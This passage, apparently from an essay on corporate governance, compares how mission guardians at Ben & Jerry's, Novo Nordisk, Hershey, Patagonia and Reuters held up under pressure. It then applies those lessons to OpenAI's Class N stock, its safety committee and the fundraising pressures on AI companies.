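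The former directors could still win something, but they lost their seats long before a court could decide whether Magnum was allowed to remove them. Fried and Reiter used Ben & Jerry's as one of their two examples of guardians whom investors can't remove, but its owner has now come very close to removing all of them.

### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces a board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes Ozempic and Wegovy. At the end of 2024 it held about 28% of the company's capital and 77% of the votes, through A shares that carry ten times as many votes as the listed B shares (Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Ownership*). The foundation's articles require it to keep control, and it can't sell the A shares, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*. A Danish government agency supervises foundations of this type.

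For years the foundation kept its distance from the company, nominating two directors and saying it supported company chairs who were independent of the foundation. Then Novo Nordisk lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and Novo's share price fell 36% between the start of 2025 and late October. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, thought the company's board had been too slow to recognize changes in the US market.

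In negotiations between the two boards, the company's directors proposed adding a few people with new skills, while the foundation wanted more extensive changes. On October 21, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the boards could not agree and that seven directors, including the chair and vice chair, would leave. The company gave the foundation's majority of the votes as one reason for calling a shareholder meeting. Shareholders met on November 14 and elected Sørensen as chair of the company, while he remained chair of the foundation.

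Other investors objected to the changes. Bloomberg's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025) reported that Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained and that a Californian teachers' pension fund planned to vote against the changes. The foundation held 77% of the votes, so it could approve them anyway.

The foundation's majority of the votes therefore let it act quickly and without a lawsuit. It helped that the foundation had a credible replacement ready in Sørensen, who had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016. OpenAI's board had no comparable replacement when it fired Altman.

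The foundation kept its votes but departed from its stated policy of keeping its distance. After the November meeting, only two of the five shareholder-elected directors were independent. Sørensen told investors that this was not the kind of governance "that we want for the future" and planned to stay for two or three years. The company elected three more directors in March 2026 as part of a plan to restore an independent majority. But the policy does not bind the foundation, which can decide for itself whether to return to it.

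Some in Denmark drew the opposite lesson from the episode. Majken Schultz, who chairs the foundation that controls the brewer Carlsberg, said in *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk* (Kongskov, 2026) that the episode had confirmed her foundation's preference for staying out of the company's boardroom. A finance professor warned in the same article that it might put foreign investors off companies controlled by foundations.

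This case is weaker evidence for a mission veto than it first appears. The foundation stepped in because it thought the company was losing commercially, an issue on which its interests were much the same as other shareholders'. It did not ask Novo Nordisk to give up profit for public health. The foundation can presumably dismiss a board for being reckless as well as for being slow, but it has not had to show whether it would.

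### The Hershey Trust tries to sell

In 1918 Milton Hershey gave most of his fortune, including control of his chocolate company, to a trust that supports a school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. By 2002 the trust held 77% of the company's votes, and company stock made up more than half of the trust's assets. That was a dangerous concentration for a charity, and the trustees decided to sell.

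News of the plan broke on July 25, 2002. The town protested, fearing layoffs. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the trustees from selling, though his office had reportedly urged them to diversify a few months earlier. On September 4 a judge barred them from committing to any sale while he considered the case. About two weeks later the trustees turned down an offer of about $12 billion from the chewing gum maker Wrigley and called off the sale.

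An appeals court upheld the order because it preserved the existing situation until a court could decide the main questions (Colins, 2002, *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*). The lower court had gone further, holding that an attorney general may ask whether a charity's decision harms the public even if its founding document allows that decision. One appeals judge dissented, warning that this would let the attorney general take part in every charity's decisions. The trust deed gave the trustees full power over investments, and the judge thought Fisher should have waited until there was an agreement to challenge.

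Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, tried to measure the cost of the intervention with an event study, which compares a share's price movement on the day of news with the movement expected from the rest of the market. The shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on the day the plan became public and fell back to $65 when the trustees abandoned it.

Klick and Sitkoff found that, after adjusting for the market, Hershey's shares rose more than 25% when the sale was proposed and fell nearly 12% after it was abandoned. They concluded that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion in shareholder wealth. About $850 million of that would have belonged to the trust, or roughly $67,000 for each resident of Hershey.

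A study of one company can't rule out that something else moved the price, although Klick and Sitkoff checked their result against competitors' shares and against randomly chosen days. The larger problem is that the number reflects what investors thought a buyer would pay, and part of that premium might have come from closing plants, the harm Fisher said he wanted to prevent. The number also doesn't measure what control is worth to a charity's mission. Control was probably worth little in this sense to the Hershey school, whose mission doesn't depend on who makes chocolate, but it could be worth nearly everything to a charity that exists to make AGI safe.

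The judge asked why the trust couldn't sell some of its shares and still keep control, which is a useful question for any nonprofit in this position. The OpenAI Foundation's Class N stock lets it sell some of its shares and keep control.

After the failed sale, the trustees promised not to give up control without the local court's approval, according to Just Food. The judge ordered them to promptly notify the attorney general of any new plan to sell, and Pennsylvania passed a law requiring charitable trustees to consider how such decisions would affect the community. The trust has kept control since. It blocked a deal with Cadbury in 2007 (Fortune, 2016), and in 2016 Mondelez gave up its $23 billion attempt to buy Hershey.

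So control survived only because an official overruled the people who held it, mainly to protect a town. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are also elected. A California attorney general who objected to a change at OpenAI might care as much about jobs in San Francisco as about the mission, and those concerns would not always favor the same decision.

### Patagonia's two kinds of stock

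In September 2022 the family that owned Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, gave it away. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting stock, 2% of the total. The Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that campaigns on the environment, received the other 98%, which carries no votes. The company was worth about $3 billion, and the family expected it to pay Holdfast around $100 million a year.

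The trust approves who sits on Patagonia's board and any change to the company's charter. It is a purpose trust, like Anthropic's, and exists to protect the company's values. If Patagonia spends more on cleaner fabrics and its profit falls, the trust loses nothing, but Holdfast receives a smaller dividend and can't vote to stop the spending.

The OpenAI Foundation holds both the controlling vote and a large financial stake. If separate nonprofits held them, the one with the vote would have no financial reason to avoid delaying a model. It would also have little money, so its staff and lawyers would need funding that the company could not cut off.

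Patagonia's structure has not faced a serious test. The company has no outside shareholders who might object, and the Chouinard family, which gave the company away, still helps guide the trust. No one yet knows what the trust will do when the company needs money and the people running the trust never knew the founder.

### Whether foundation-owned companies do well

Research does not support the assumption, often made by investors, that a company controlled by a charity will perform badly because nobody in charge gets rich if it does well. Most of this research comes from Denmark, where foundations control several of the largest companies.

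Steen Thomsen, a Danish economist, compared foundation-owned companies with others among the 300 largest in Denmark between 1982 and 1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones performed no worse. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen later studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and found that those with more "managerial distance" from their foundations were more profitable. Managerial distance is roughly how separate the foundation's governance is from the company's, for example because different people sit on the two boards.

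That result bears directly on OpenAI, whose boards overlap. Hansmann and Thomsen measured profit, not faithfulness to a mission, but the likely reason, that directors judge a company's performance better when they aren't judging themselves, applies to both. Another possible explanation is that well-run companies find it easier to separate the two boards.

Foundation-owned companies also seem to last longer than other companies. Supporters of steward ownership often quote Danish figures showing that about 60% survive for forty years, compared with about 10% of other companies. Much of this gap may come from selection, because founders don't usually give a company to a foundation until it has succeeded.

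Suppose 1,000 companies start in the same year, and 250 are left after twenty years and 100 after forty. Now suppose that in year twenty, a randomly selected group of the 250 surviving founders give their companies to foundations, and that this has no effect on survival. Of those companies, 40% will last forty years, compared with 10% of all the companies that started. Foundation ownership would seem to quadruple the chance of survival.

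Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing companies of the same age. They can't easily adjust for the kind of founder who gives a company away, or for such founders' tendency to own stable businesses with plenty of cash. Survival is also a slightly odd measure of success here, because a successful company that accepts a takeover may disappear from the data just like one that fails. Hershey would have counted as a company that didn't survive if its trustees had accepted Wrigley's offer. A company whose foundation isn't allowed to sell it can't drop out of the data this way.

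The research therefore gives investors some reassurance that charity control need not ruin a company, but none of these studies measured whether foundations protect a mission when doing so is expensive.

### Which designs held

The cases differ most in who could remove the guardian, and in whether the guardian could give its powers away.

| Guardian | Could the company or its owner remove it? | Could it give up its power? | What happened under pressure |
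|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters' trustees | No | Yes, by approving a buyer | They waived the 15% limit in exchange for promises |
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | In practice, yes | It didn't offer to | It lost its independent directors while its lawsuit continued |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | No | No, its articles forbid it | It replaced most of the company's board |
| Hershey Trust | No | Yes, until a court intervened | It kept control against its own trustees' wishes |
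| Patagonia Purpose Trust | No | Not tested | Not tested |

Voting stock was much stronger than a contract dividing responsibilities. Novo Nordisk's directors left without a fight because they knew they would be outvoted, whereas Ben & Jerry's directors have spent years arguing about what their agreement meant. Ownership also mattered, because it gave Unilever and later Magnum influence over Ben & Jerry's chief executive, budget and board rules.

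Vetoes also did better when they had a clear trigger, such as a shareholder passing 15% or the company being for sale. No one could say for certain whether ending ice-cream sales in the West Bank was a matter of mission or operations.

By these standards, OpenAI's Class N stock carries strong rights. It resembles the Novo Nordisk Foundation's A shares, except that the OpenAI Foundation is allowed to give it up. If the Foundation promised to get a court's approval first, as the Hershey trustees did, that difference would mostly disappear.

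The Safety and Security Committee's approval right looks more like the Ben & Jerry's agreement. It too depends on a contract that gives a guardian authority over one subject, "safety and security", and leaves the rest to the business. But the OpenAI Foundation can replace the company's directors, a power Ben & Jerry's board never had over its parent company. If the company read the committee's powers too narrowly, the Foundation could replace the directors instead of relying on a judge.

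### Where an AI company is different

None of these companies needs to raise money from investors the way an AI company does. Patagonia has no outside investors. Novo Nordisk's dividends for 2025 total about DKK 52 billion, based on the per-share amount announced in Novo Nordisk (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, raised $122 billion from investors in a single round.

Novo Nordisk's structure would make fundraising on that scale difficult. The foundation's voting majority is safe enough, because the company could issue about 7.4 billion new B shares, well over one and a half times its current total, before the A shares fell below half of the votes. But the foundation has also decided to hold at least 25.5% of the capital. Unless the foundation bought new shares, the company could increase its share count by only about 10% before the foundation fell below that level. OpenAI's March 2026 round would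 have exceeded that 10% limit if all the money bought new shares.

A separate class like Class N avoids this arithmetic, but each new investor can still ask for weaker vetoes as a condition of investing, and a company that must raise more money next year can't refuse everyone. Reuters' trustees gave way partly because they thought a larger owner would make the agency financially secure. An AI company would probably face more pressure than Reuters did because it also has to fund data centers.

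The second difference is speed. The Reuters merger took eleven months from agreement to completion. The attorney general needed twelve days to get his order against the Hershey trustees, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation needed 24 days to change a board whose members had already agreed to leave. 21 months after the second Ben & Jerry's lawsuit began, a judge was still deciding which claims could proceed. But within days of a crash that should have been a warning, OpenAI restarted the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. A guardian can act that quickly only if it already has the information and the company needs its approval before proceeding.

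An AI company's staff can also leave more easily than Novo Nordisk's could, and take more of the company's value with them. Novo Nordisk had 78,400 employees when its board changed, and it also had factories and patents that a rival could not get by hiring its staff. In 2023, OpenAI's employees nearly moved to Microsoft over a weekend.

Lastly, the guardian of an AI company has to make a different kind of decision. A proposed sale of a famous company is public, slow and easy to recognize, so protesters in Hershey had seven weeks to organize. Whether to keep training a model is a technical judgment that a few people make in private, often with incomplete test results. Most of the successes outside AI involved keeping control of a company or choosing who ran it. Of the guardians discussed here, only Ben & Jerry's board fought its owner over the company's day-to-day conduct, and it has lost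 nearly every dispute.
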